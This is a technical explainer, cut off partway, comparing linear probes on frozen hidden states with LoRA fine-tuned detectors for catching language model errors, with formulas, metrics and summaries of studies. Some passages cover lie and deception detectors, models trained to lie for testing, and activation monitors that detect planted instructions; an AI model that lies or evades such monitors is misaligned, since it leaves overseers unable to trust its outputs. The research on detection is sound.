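# Linear probes and fine-tuned classifiers for detecting language model errors

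## What a probe and a fine-tuned detector are, and what they are asked to find

Linear probes and fine-tuned classifiers are two kinds of detector for language model errors. A language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece, and the fluency of its output is a poor guide to whether it is right. Both detectors give each answer a score that should be high when the answer is wrong. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers the model already computes when it runs, and it leaves the model unchanged. A fine-tuned detector is made by training the model further, which changes some or all of its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), until it predicts whether an answer is wrong.

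People often call these mistakes hallucinations, but the word has no settled meaning. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that counted 31 frameworks for it, and itself uses the word for errors of every type. "Model error" is a plainer term for a language model's answer that turns out to be wrong when someone checks it against a reference or gives it to a grader.

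### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Every layer adjusts the vector, using the vectors of the tokens that came before. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) examines two models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. In either model, a 50-token answer produces 1,600 hidden states. The model uses them to choose its next token, and a detector can use them to look for errors.

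Information flows only forwards through the text, so the hidden state at the last token of a question cannot depend on the answer, while the state at the last token of the answer can reflect both. The choice of token therefore limits what a detector can predict, and which layer and token work best is itself a research question. Reading hidden states also requires access to the model's internals, known as the "white-box" setting, which customers who use a model only through a company's interface do not have.

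### The linear probe

Write h for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe has one weight for each of them, together the vector w, and one constant b. Its output is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the products. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. For example, z = 0 gives p = 0.5, z = 2 gives 0.88 and z = −2 gives 0.12. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, apply this formula to every token of a long answer, so that p is the probability that the token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it. The probe can succeed only if wrong answers tend to fall on one side of a flat boundary and correct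 ones on the other.

Logistic regression is the usual way to find w and b. With y = 1 for a wrong answer and y = 0 for a correct one, it looks for the values that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

over N labelled examples. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives the same formula for a probe of grammaticality. The first part is a price for misplaced confidence. A wrong answer with a score of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a wrong answer with a score of 0.1 costs 2.30. The second part charges for large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples could otherwise fit the accidents of those examples. Researchers choose α by trying several values on data they kept out of training. The problem is convex, meaning that it has no false bottoms in which the search can get stuck, so the result does not hang on a lucky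 starting point.

A cruder recipe skips the search. Average the hidden states for correct answers, average those for incorrect answers, and subtract one from the other. In the notation of Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, w = μ_true − μ_false, and a new state gets the score

(h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, 1) for incorrect ones. Then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new state at (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, on the correct side; flip the sign and it becomes an error score. The second number counts for nothing, since its average is the same in both groups. Logistic regression might still use that number if it helped to cancel noise in the first, which makes it more powerful and also gives it more room to pick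 up quirks of the training set.

Marks and Tegmark introduced this difference-of-means direction as "mass-mean probing" in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) and reported that it identified truth directions better than other linear techniques. It also serves as a check on fitted probes, because it has no learned weights and any success it has must come from how the hidden states are arranged. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares it with logistic regression on medical questions for this reason.

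The literature often uses the word "probe" more loosely than this definition does. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) applies it to four classifiers, including a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network that can draw curved boundaries. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier is also a multi-layer perceptron, with three hidden layers. So is the "Probe" in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024), a paper that later arguments about linear probes often rely on. Training any of these classifiers leaves the underlying language model unchanged.

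### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning can use the same labelled examples as a probe, but it changes the language model itself. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model slightly at each step to lower the loss. For a large model, this takes a lot of compute and produces a second model as big as the first.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheaper version. Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying a vector x by a large matrix of weights W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave W as it is and add the product of two thin matrices, so that

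Wx becomes Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is far smaller than d or k. When d and k are 4,096 and r is 8, the rank Kapoor and colleagues used, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B and A.

Only a probe uses frozen features, which are the hidden states of a model that nobody has retrained for the detection task. LoRA freezes the weights W but not the hidden states. Once B is no longer zero, the layer's output changes, and so does every hidden state computed from it. Training a LoRA detector shifts these hidden states to make the label easier to predict.

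There are two common ways to get a score from the altered model. The first is to add a classification head, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and is trained together with the adapters. Obeso and colleagues use the linear probe formula above as the head. They call the result a "LoRA probe", but it is a fine-tuned detector because the adapters change the layers below the head. The second way is to keep the model's ordinary output. Kapoor and colleagues append a question about whether the answer is correct, with one token standing for "no" and another for "yes", and train the adapters so that the model puts its probability on the right token. The probability of "yes" is then the confidence score, and one minus that is the error score. Kapoor and colleagues test this variant, "LoRA + Prompt", alongside a LoRA detector with a head.

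### Four different targets

Either method will learn whatever label it gets, and the literature uses at least four that are easy to run together.

The first target is whether the model's own answer is correct. Orgad and colleagues ask a model questions with known answers, let it respond freely, and label each response by comparing it with the known answer. A question about the capital of Connecticut, the response "Hartford" and the label "correct" make one training example. The labels apply only to that model, because another model would get different questions wrong. Obeso and colleagues label each name, date or citation within a long answer, using a stronger model with web search.

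The second target is whether a statement is true, whoever wrote it. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics, mostly by filling templates from tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and replacing the 1 with 34, from another row of the table, makes it false. The model under study processes these sentences but does not generate them.

A third group of studies examines whether the model believes what it says. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of lying, which is making a false statement while believing it to be false. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or have learned a reflex with no belief behind it. The paper surveys seven families of models that other researchers had trained to misbehave for test purposes, and finds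 limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Whether language models have beliefs at all is debated, as *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) acknowledges. It uses consistency as a working substitute, treating a model as holding a belief if its answers agree across related questions.

The last target is whether the model will answer correctly, predicted from the question alone. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, call this P(IK), for "I know", and distinguish it from P(True), the probability that one particular answer is correct. They drew 30 answers to each question and used the share that were correct as the value to predict. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) makes a similar distinction between P(IK) and the truth of a statement, and trains a separate probe for each. Kadavath and colleagues point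 out that a detector trained to predict P(IK) might learn how hard a question is in general rather than whether this model knows the answer.

One example shows how far the labels can diverge. Suppose a model says that the capital of Connecticut is New Haven.

| How the model came to say "New Haven" | Is its answer correct? | Is the statement true? | Does it believe the statement? | Will it answer correctly? |
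|---|---|---|---|---|
| It names New Haven every time | No | No | Yes | No |
| It names Hartford in 20 of 30 samples, and this is one of the other 10 | No | No | No settled belief | Probably (0.67) |
| It names Hartford every time, until a prompt tells it to lie | No | No | No | Yes, without that prompt |

The first two columns match only because the statement is the model's own answer. If a user wrote "Hartford is the capital of Connecticut", a truth detector should classify the sentence as true, even when applied to the model that always says New Haven. The top row matters most for error detection, because an error detector should flag the answer there, while a perfect lie detector would not, since the model is sincere. A classifier that detects a conflict between what a model says and what it otherwise holds to be true would catch the lie in the bottom row but miss the honest mistake in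 the top row.

The belief column also depends on which of a model's answers counts as its belief. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) prompt models to play a staunch conspiracy theorist and ask whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set. The models say yes in character, but say the landing was real when they answer as ordinary assistants. Von Klinski and colleagues label the in-character answer a lie because they measure lying against the model's "default belief", which is what the ordinary assistant says consistently over five samples when it has no incentive to lie. Cooney and colleagues warn that role-play may lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely, in which case the same answer would not be a lie under their definition. The two groups can therefore label the same hidden state differently. Lying is also easily confused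 with falsehood. Azaria and Mitchell refer to lying in their title, but their labels record only whether sentences are true.

### How researchers score a detector

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs of a wrong answer and a correct one. The wrong answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

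AUROC needs no cut-off between "flag" and "let through", but anyone who uses a detector has to choose one. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of wrong answers the detector catches when the cut-off lets it flag, say, 10% of the correct ones. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, Obeso and colleagues' LoRA detector reached an AUROC of 0.90 and a recall of 0.72 at that rate. Among 1,000 items of which 100 are wrong, such a detector would catch 72 of the wrong ones and mistakenly flag 90 of the 900 correct ones. The two measures can rank detectors differently. On mathematics problems with the same model, the LoRA detector had a slightly higher AUROC than the linear probe (0.875 against 0.864) but a lower recall (0.65 against 0.69).

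Neither measure shows whether a detector's scores are accurate as probabilities. If a detector gives 100 answers a 90% chance of being correct and only 70 are, its confidence is 20 points too high, even though it may rank the answers very well. Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages such gaps. Kadavath and colleagues sort the predictions into ten groups of equal size, compare the average stated confidence in each group with the share that was correct, and average the differences. Halving every score would not change a detector's AUROC but could make its calibration much worse. In Kapoor and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for departing from the original model cut the ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, while the AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%. A raw difference-of-means score has to be converted into a probability before its calibration error can be measured.

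### Origins and the positions in dispute

Linear probes began as a tool for studying neural networks rather than for catching errors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure. In one network, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they tested. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added a "value head" to a language model to output P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. They fine-tuned the entire model along with the head, which makes their system an early fine-tuned detector, although Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe it as a probe similar to their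 own. A year later, Azaria and Mitchell left the model unchanged and trained a small neural network on its hidden states, always testing it on a topic absent from the training data. It told true sentences from false ones with 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model, while prompting the model with a few solved examples barely beat guessing. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) still includes their design as a comparison method for medical answers, with logistic regression on the last layer in place of the neural network.

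This work has led to four positions. One is that the model's frozen features are enough. Its supporters can cite Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who fitted a difference-of-means direction on trivia questions and found that it also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, though not on mathematical word problems. Kapoor and colleagues argue the opposite, that good performance on open-ended answers requires training through the model so that its features can change.

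More sceptical researchers suspect that both methods learn shortcuts, which are features such as topic or phrasing that correlate with correctness in the training data but don't determine it. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing linear probes for truth, lying and deception, and every one failed at least one of three tests in which truth conflicted with a likely shortcut, such as how probable a response was or whether it followed instructions. Fine-tuned detectors have a similar problem. Kapoor and colleagues replaced all the answers in their training set with incorrect ones and kept the old labels, so that only the questions could help predict the labels. The fine-tuned detector got much worse but still did about as well as their frozen probe.

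The remaining position is that the text alone is nearly enough to detect errors, and that hidden states add little. Kapoor and colleagues found that their frozen probe was matched by a classifier trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from the text. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran a comparable test on questions alone, and the text-based classifier did slightly better than the probe on the trivia it had trained on but much worse on the other factual datasets.

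## The case for probes on frozen models

Supporters of linear probes argue that when a language model answers a question, it also computes signs of how reliable the answer is, such as whether a name in the question is familiar. Many of the properties that models compute correspond to directions in their hidden states, and a linear probe can measure any property that does. The probe does almost no computation itself, so whatever it finds must already have been in the model. Supporters conclude that finding a model's errors doesn't require retraining it.

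A probe leaves the model unchanged, so earlier tests of the model remain valid. It also adds little computation, since checking one hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 multiplications, while a model with eight billion weights needs billions to produce a single token. Once they had saved the hidden states, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probes in under three minutes on an ordinary processor.

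### Why a straight line might be enough

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) points out that people use the term to mean at least three things. The first is that changing a concept always moves a vector in the same direction, so the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept, which is all that error detection needs. The third is that adding a vector to a hidden state changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts.

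The last step of a language model gives some reason to expect that measurement to work. The model turns the text so far, x, into a final hidden state λ(x). It also has a vector γ(y) for every word y in its vocabulary, and the probability of y coming next is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

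The right-hand side is a linear probe whose weights are the difference between two word vectors. If the differences for other male and female pairs point the same way, one direction measures gender for all of them. Park and colleagues prove this and find such directions for various concepts in LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for these directions. In a simplified mathematical model of next-word prediction, the training objective and gradient descent (the usual procedure for adjusting weights) together promote linear representations of concepts.

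Neither result covers correctness. The proof applies to concepts that anyone can read off the output word, such as its language or gender, but no one can tell from the word "Hartford" alone whether it answers the question. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are approximately linear, from a strong one, that nearly all of them are. The case for probes needs only the weak version, as long as reliability is one of the approximately linear features, which has to be tested by experiment.

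Strictly speaking, any information a probe finds "already in the model" was already in the input text, because, as Alain and Bengio note, a layer can't contain more information about a label than the layer it was computed from. The layers change how easy the information is to use. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion, which doesn't help a person in danger if it comes as a printout of the file's raw code. A linear probe can't do that kind of conversion, so when it succeeds, the network must have done it, though not necessarily as a result of training. In a test on handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers with random weights cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A probe's success therefore shows that a property is easy to read, but not whether the model represents it for any purpose.

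### Errors in addition

Addition is a good test of the first step of the argument, because researchers know both the right answer and what the model should have computed. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave sums of two three-digit numbers to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They took the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so they focused on the hundreds digit, which was wrong in nearly every incorrect answer. Their dataset had 800 sums, half of which the model got wrong, and they kept 30% for testing.

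Some probes predicted the digit the model was about to write, with about 92% accuracy in the last few layers. Others predicted the correct digit with over 90% accuracy. Since the model was wrong on half the sums, a probe that copied its output would have found the correct digit only about half the time. The hidden states must therefore contain information about the right answer that doesn't appear in the output.

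Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes were reading the two numbers and doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, probes could recover the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, so if they were doing the addition, they should have been able to predict the result there too. They predicted it well only in much deeper layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result rather than find a clean copy of it.

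Sun and colleagues flagged a sum when the digit they predicted the model would write differed from the digit they predicted was correct. They tried several versions of this method, as well as a small neural network trained directly to classify sums as right or wrong. Most of these detectors were more than 90% accurate and the best reached about 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar on Microsoft's Phi-3. Without further training, the detectors were still about 85% accurate on addition steps inside word problems. When the researchers used one to decide which of those steps Gemma should redo, it flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. Gemma fixed up to 12% of the flagged wrong steps and, with most wordings of the request, did not make any of the correct ones wrong.

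This is good evidence that frozen features contain signs of error, but weaker evidence that errors lie along one direction, since none of the detectors was a single linear probe for correctness. The balanced dataset also makes the task look easier than it would be in practice. Gemma gets only about 1% of these sums wrong. If a detector were 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers, then in 10,000 sums it would catch 99 of 104 errors and flag 495 correct answers, so only one in six flagged answers would be wrong.

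Two other experiments also support using probes on frozen models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct value in 74% of cases where the model had given a wrong one, compared with about 2% for guessing. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that used 30 instead of 7 for the number of days in a week and then rated its confidence at five out of five. A logistic regression probe gave the same solution an error score of 0.93. This type of probe had an AUROC of 0.955 over 100 solutions, a small sample for a probe whose input is a vector of thousands of numbers.

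### Predicting success before there is an answer

If models compute signs of reliability as they read a question, a probe should work even before the model answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this with their difference-of-means direction on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using the hidden state at the end of each question. They chose the best layer for each model on 10,000 trivia questions, fitted the direction on the remaining trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to five other datasets.

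They compared it with the model's own stated confidence, from 0 to 100%, and with their text-based classifier, which was trained on the same trivia labels using question embeddings from an OpenAI model. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same source as training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
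| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic ("What is 5 plus 2?") | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The arithmetic row is the most striking, because a direction learned from trivia questions should help with sums only if it reflects something general, such as confidence. Answers of "I don't know" support that reading. They counted as wrong in training, so low scores were expected, but they scored even lower than wrong answers the model had attempted. When one model gave a wrong birth year with a high score, it was often off by only a few years.

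The text classifier beat the probe on the medal questions for one of the six models, and the 70-billion-parameter model's stated confidence beat the probe on simple arithmetic (0.91 against 0.84). No method worked well on word problems.

That last failure seems to come partly from training on trivia. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes directly on mathematics and programming questions, again using only hidden states from before the answer. For a small model specialised in mathematics, the probes' average AUROC over three sets of problems was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on the words in the question and 0.61 for one based on its length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar gap in predicting whether a program will pass its tests (0.88 for the probe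 against 0.66 for prompt length). For a small general-purpose model, however, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that question length predicted success in mathematics better than the probe did (0.73 against 0.68).

Their results also limit how much of this signal can be specific to the model. On contest problems rated for difficulty from students' results, linear probes predicted the human ratings with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. Hidden states seem to reflect what people find hard more clearly than what the model will get wrong. Even so, a probe trained on the model's results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did, so some of the signal is specific to the model.

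The linear signal also weakened when the model reasoned for longer. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, raising the reasoning setting from low to high increased accuracy from 87% to 92% but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network trained on the same kind of hidden states still reached 0.76. This complicates the argument for linear probes, because the hidden states still contained the information but a linear probe no longer captured most of it.

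### Verifiers without a second model

Developers often check a model's solutions with a verifier, a second language model fine-tuned to judge whether an answer is correct. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) tried to replace the second model with LiLaVe, a system that scores the first model's hidden states. LiLaVe takes states from five layers at each of the last 16 tokens of a solution, scores each of the 80 separately, and averages the scores. They trained it on 5,000 solutions per benchmark from Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with two verifiers that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same model on more than 250,000 examples.

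| Benchmark (AUROC) | LiLaVe | Token probabilities | Verifier trained on Mistral's solutions | Verifier trained on DeepSeekMath's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| GSM-Symbolic, harder version | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MATH500 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

LiLaVe outperformed the Mistral-based verifier on four of the five benchmarks and the DeepSeekMath-based one on two. That is impressive for a system that runs on a laptop, but the comparison was not controlled. The other two verifiers had about 50 times as much training data, while LiLaVe had the advantage of learning from the same model it was evaluating, on the same or closely related problems.

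LiLaVe is also not a linear probe. Its classifier, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and Piotrowski and colleagues chose it because logistic regression did worse. Their results therefore support using frozen features more than the linear hypothesis. They also ran solutions written by Phi-3.5-mini through Llama and scored them from Llama's hidden states. This worked almost as well as using Phi's own states on most benchmarks and slightly better on one, so at least some of what LiLaVe detects is available to any capable model that reads the solution.

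LiLaVe scores were useful for choosing which solutions Llama should correct. Asking it to correct all its solutions lowered its accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points, because it made many correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose when it was asked to correct only the solutions with low scores, with clear gains on two of the four benchmarks tested.

### A very large margin over sampling

The most lopsided result in favour of probes is in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026). Aiersilan tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets, for 12 model-dataset pairs. The linear probes had AUROCs from 0.904 to 1.000. The rival detectors sampled several answers to each prompt and treated disagreement among them as a sign of error, and none had an AUROC above 0.541.

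Most of that gap comes from how the datasets were built. Each prompt came with a true answer and a false one, both taken from the benchmark rather than written by the models. The probe used the hidden state at the end of the answer being scored, while the sampling methods were given only the prompt. They therefore gave both answers much the same score, so their AUROC was bound to be close to 0.5. Aiersilan acknowledges this and expects sampling to do better on the model's own answers.

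The probes' scores still show that hidden states separate true answers from false ones, and a small neural network scored at most 0.01 higher than the linear probe. But the scores measure how well the probes detect the truth of supplied statements rather than model error. They also come from at most 400 items per dataset, with the best layer reported for each pair. They are little evidence that probes catch a model's own mistakes better or worse than sampling does.

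### The comparison that is missing

Even if a probe beat sampling or token probabilities in a fair comparison, that would not show whether probes are better than fine-tuned detectors. Probes and fine-tuned detectors both learn from hundreds or thousands of labelled answers, while sampling and token probabilities use none, so the result may show only that labels help. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) has this problem. It trains a logistic regression probe at every layer to detect mistakes in a model's calls to external software tools, but the only other detector it tests is perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to its own output.

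The probe's lead tends to shrink when researchers compare it with a fine-tuned classifier. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response to predict whether an answer will be correct, in cases where the model hasn't yet stated its answer. A probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features and 0.641 for a classifier based on word counts. DeBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned to judge the same text, reached 0.770, which is a tie given the size of the test. A different small model tuned with LoRA reached only 0.552, so fine-tuning doesn't always work well. Both fine-tuned models were separate models reading the text, so neither result shows what would happen if the original model were retrained.

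Supporters of probes can reply that a tie is good enough, because a probe takes less compute and leaves the model unchanged. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe nearly tied with their LoRA detector on mathematics, which fits that reply. *HARISSA* (2026), which uses probes to manage a small model running on a user's own device, supports it only in part. Its probe on the question beat a text classifier on every task, as supporters would predict. But training the model to predict correctness improved the probe on the answer while barely changing the answers. When the researchers refitted the probes on the original model's frozen states, the system's accuracy fell by 2.5 points on one set of medical questions and 5.5 on another.

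## The case for training through the model

The result of *HARISSA* weakens the case for frozen probes. If retraining a model makes its errors easier to detect while its answers stay nearly the same, a linear probe on the original hidden states must have missed some of the evidence. Supporters of fine-tuning argue that pretraining adjusts a model's weights to predict the next token, which the model can do well without working out whether the answer it has just finished is right. On this account, signs of an error may be spread over several hidden states, or be present in one of them in a form that a weighted sum can't use. Training through the model changes its computation so that the classifier can use this evidence.

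### Why a probe might miss evidence that is there

Suppose a long answer states that a chemist was born in 1912 and, three sentences later, that she turned 30 in 1950. At least one of these claims must be wrong. The hidden states at each date reflect that date, but predicting a new paragraph or a stop at the end of the answer does not generally require comparing the two. A probe on the last token will catch the contradiction only if the model compared the dates anyway and carried the result forward.

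Giving the probe both states doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each claim is represented by a single number, u or v, which is either +1 or −1, and the claims clash when the numbers differ. A linear probe on both computes au + bv + c, which should be positive for a clash and negative otherwise. The outputs for the two clashing cases, a − b + c and −a + b + c, add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The outputs for the two matching cases, a + b + c and −a − b + c, also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. An earlier step has to compare the two numbers, and the layers of a language model can learn to do that if training rewards it.

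Some results from frozen models are consistent with the case for training through the model. Sun and colleagues caught errors in addition by comparing the readings of two probes outside the model. When Lugoloobi and colleagues let a model reason for longer, a small neural network held up better than their linear probe. In both cases the hidden states contained information that a single weighted sum could not extract, but neither experiment shows that retraining would have done better.

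### What the gradient can change

Training works by calculating how the loss would respond to a small change in each adjustable number. For one answer with label y and score p = sigmoid(w·h + b), two of these derivatives are

∂L/∂w = (p − y)h  and  ∂L/∂h = (p − y)w

Fitting a probe uses the derivative of the loss with respect to its weights w. The derivative with respect to the hidden state h shows how h would have to change to reduce the loss. If a wrong answer (y = 1) gets a score of only p = 0.1, then p − y is −0.9, and moving h slightly in the direction of w would lower the loss, but h can't change when the model is frozen.

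A LoRA detector can, by means of backpropagation, which passes derivatives down from layer to layer. Take a layer whose output is Wx + BAx, and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. Each token then contributes

∂L/∂B = g(Ax)ᵀ  and  ∂L/∂A = Bᵀgxᵀ

B starts at zero, so the derivative for A is zero at first and A cannot change until B does. Every token that influenced the score contributes to the derivatives. A single label at the end of an answer can therefore change how the model processes "1912" near the beginning.

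Adapters can also change how information moves between tokens. In the attention part of each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and adds up their values, giving more weight to closer matches. Adapters on the query and key matrices change which earlier tokens the last token draws on, while adapters on the value matrix change what information it takes from them.

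In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) isolate this gathering step. They let the model finish its answer, append a question about its behaviour, and switch the adapters on only from a special token onwards. Training therefore leaves the earlier hidden states unchanged and can only affect how later tokens use them. In a preliminary test, they add a random vector, with either a plus or a minus sign, to one hidden state of Qwen3-14B at its answer token. The adapters learn to report the sign, although the text contains no clue to it.

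A linear probe on the altered state would probably have found the sign too, but training the adapters did not require anyone to specify where to look. Oldfield and colleagues point out that a probe on selected layers depends on the property being readable there. Their main experiments test whether the adapters can predict that a hint or a planted instruction changed a model's answer, rather than that the answer is wrong. *IntroLM* (2026) uses a similar switch to predict something closer to model error, the quality of the model's answer, before the model starts writing. Its adapters act only on a token added after the prompt.

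### Multiple choice and open questions

The best-known evidence that detectors need to be trained through the model comes from Kapoor and colleagues in 2024. They used the original and chat versions of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B. They trained their detectors on about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 benchmarks, on subjects such as science, reading comprehension and common sense.

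They tested the detectors on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, in two forms. In the multiple-choice form, the model picked a letter. For the open-ended form, they removed the options, let the model write its own answer, and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether that answer matched the correct one. In a check on five subjects, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy figure for one model differed from the human graders' figure by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The average difference was 16.8 points when they graded by searching the response for the exact words of the correct answer.

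The comparison had three detectors. "Probe" is a small neural network applied to the last layer of the frozen model. "LoRA" uses the same network but adds adapters to the model beneath it, so comparing it with "Probe" isolates the effect of letting the features change. "LoRA + Prompt" keeps the adapters but replaces the network with a question asking the model whether the answer is correct.

On multiple-choice questions, Probe beat the methods that needed no correctness labels, such as the model's stated confidence or agreement among ten sampled answers. On open-ended questions, however, Kapoor and colleagues found that good performance required both the adapters and the correctness question. The best result there from prompting alone, in which they asked LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral models about their own answers, was much worse than that of the weakest fine-tuned detector, which used LLaMA-2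 7B.

The argument about gathering evidence predicts this difference. A multiple-choice answer is one token, so the model has to compare all the options when it writes the letter, and signs that the choice was close may remain at that point. Consistent with this, the probability of the chosen letter predicted correctness well, and did so better in more capable models. An open-ended answer spreads the choice over several tokens, and its probability also depends on how many other ways there are to say the same thing. Perplexity generally failed to predict whether open-ended answers were correct. This explanation of the probe's weakness fits the results of Kapoor and colleagues, but they did not test it.

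Training through the model also created a problem that they had to correct. They added a penalty for moving away from the original model, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p is the original model's distribution over the next token, q is the altered model's, and m is the average of the two, then the penalty is proportional to

½[KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m)]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The penalty is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Its benefit was almost entirely in calibration, since an unrestrained detector ranked answers nearly as well but gave badly wrong probabilities.

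These experiments don't justify the broader claim that frozen features are insufficient. Probe used only the last layer, and a different layer might have worked better. Its input also included only the question and proposed answer, without the correctness question, whose tokens let the model combine information about the answer even before any weights change. A probe trained on the frozen state after that question would have separated the effect of the wording from that of the adapters.

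### Fabricated names, dates and citations

Obeso and colleagues made a closer comparison, with a linear probe and much longer answers. They started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts asking for detailed factual answers, and wrote roughly ten times as many new ones, which they called LongFact++. The new prompts ask about specialised topics, famous people, court cases and research that requires citations. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each item in the answers as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. Items with either of the last two labels counted as fabricated.

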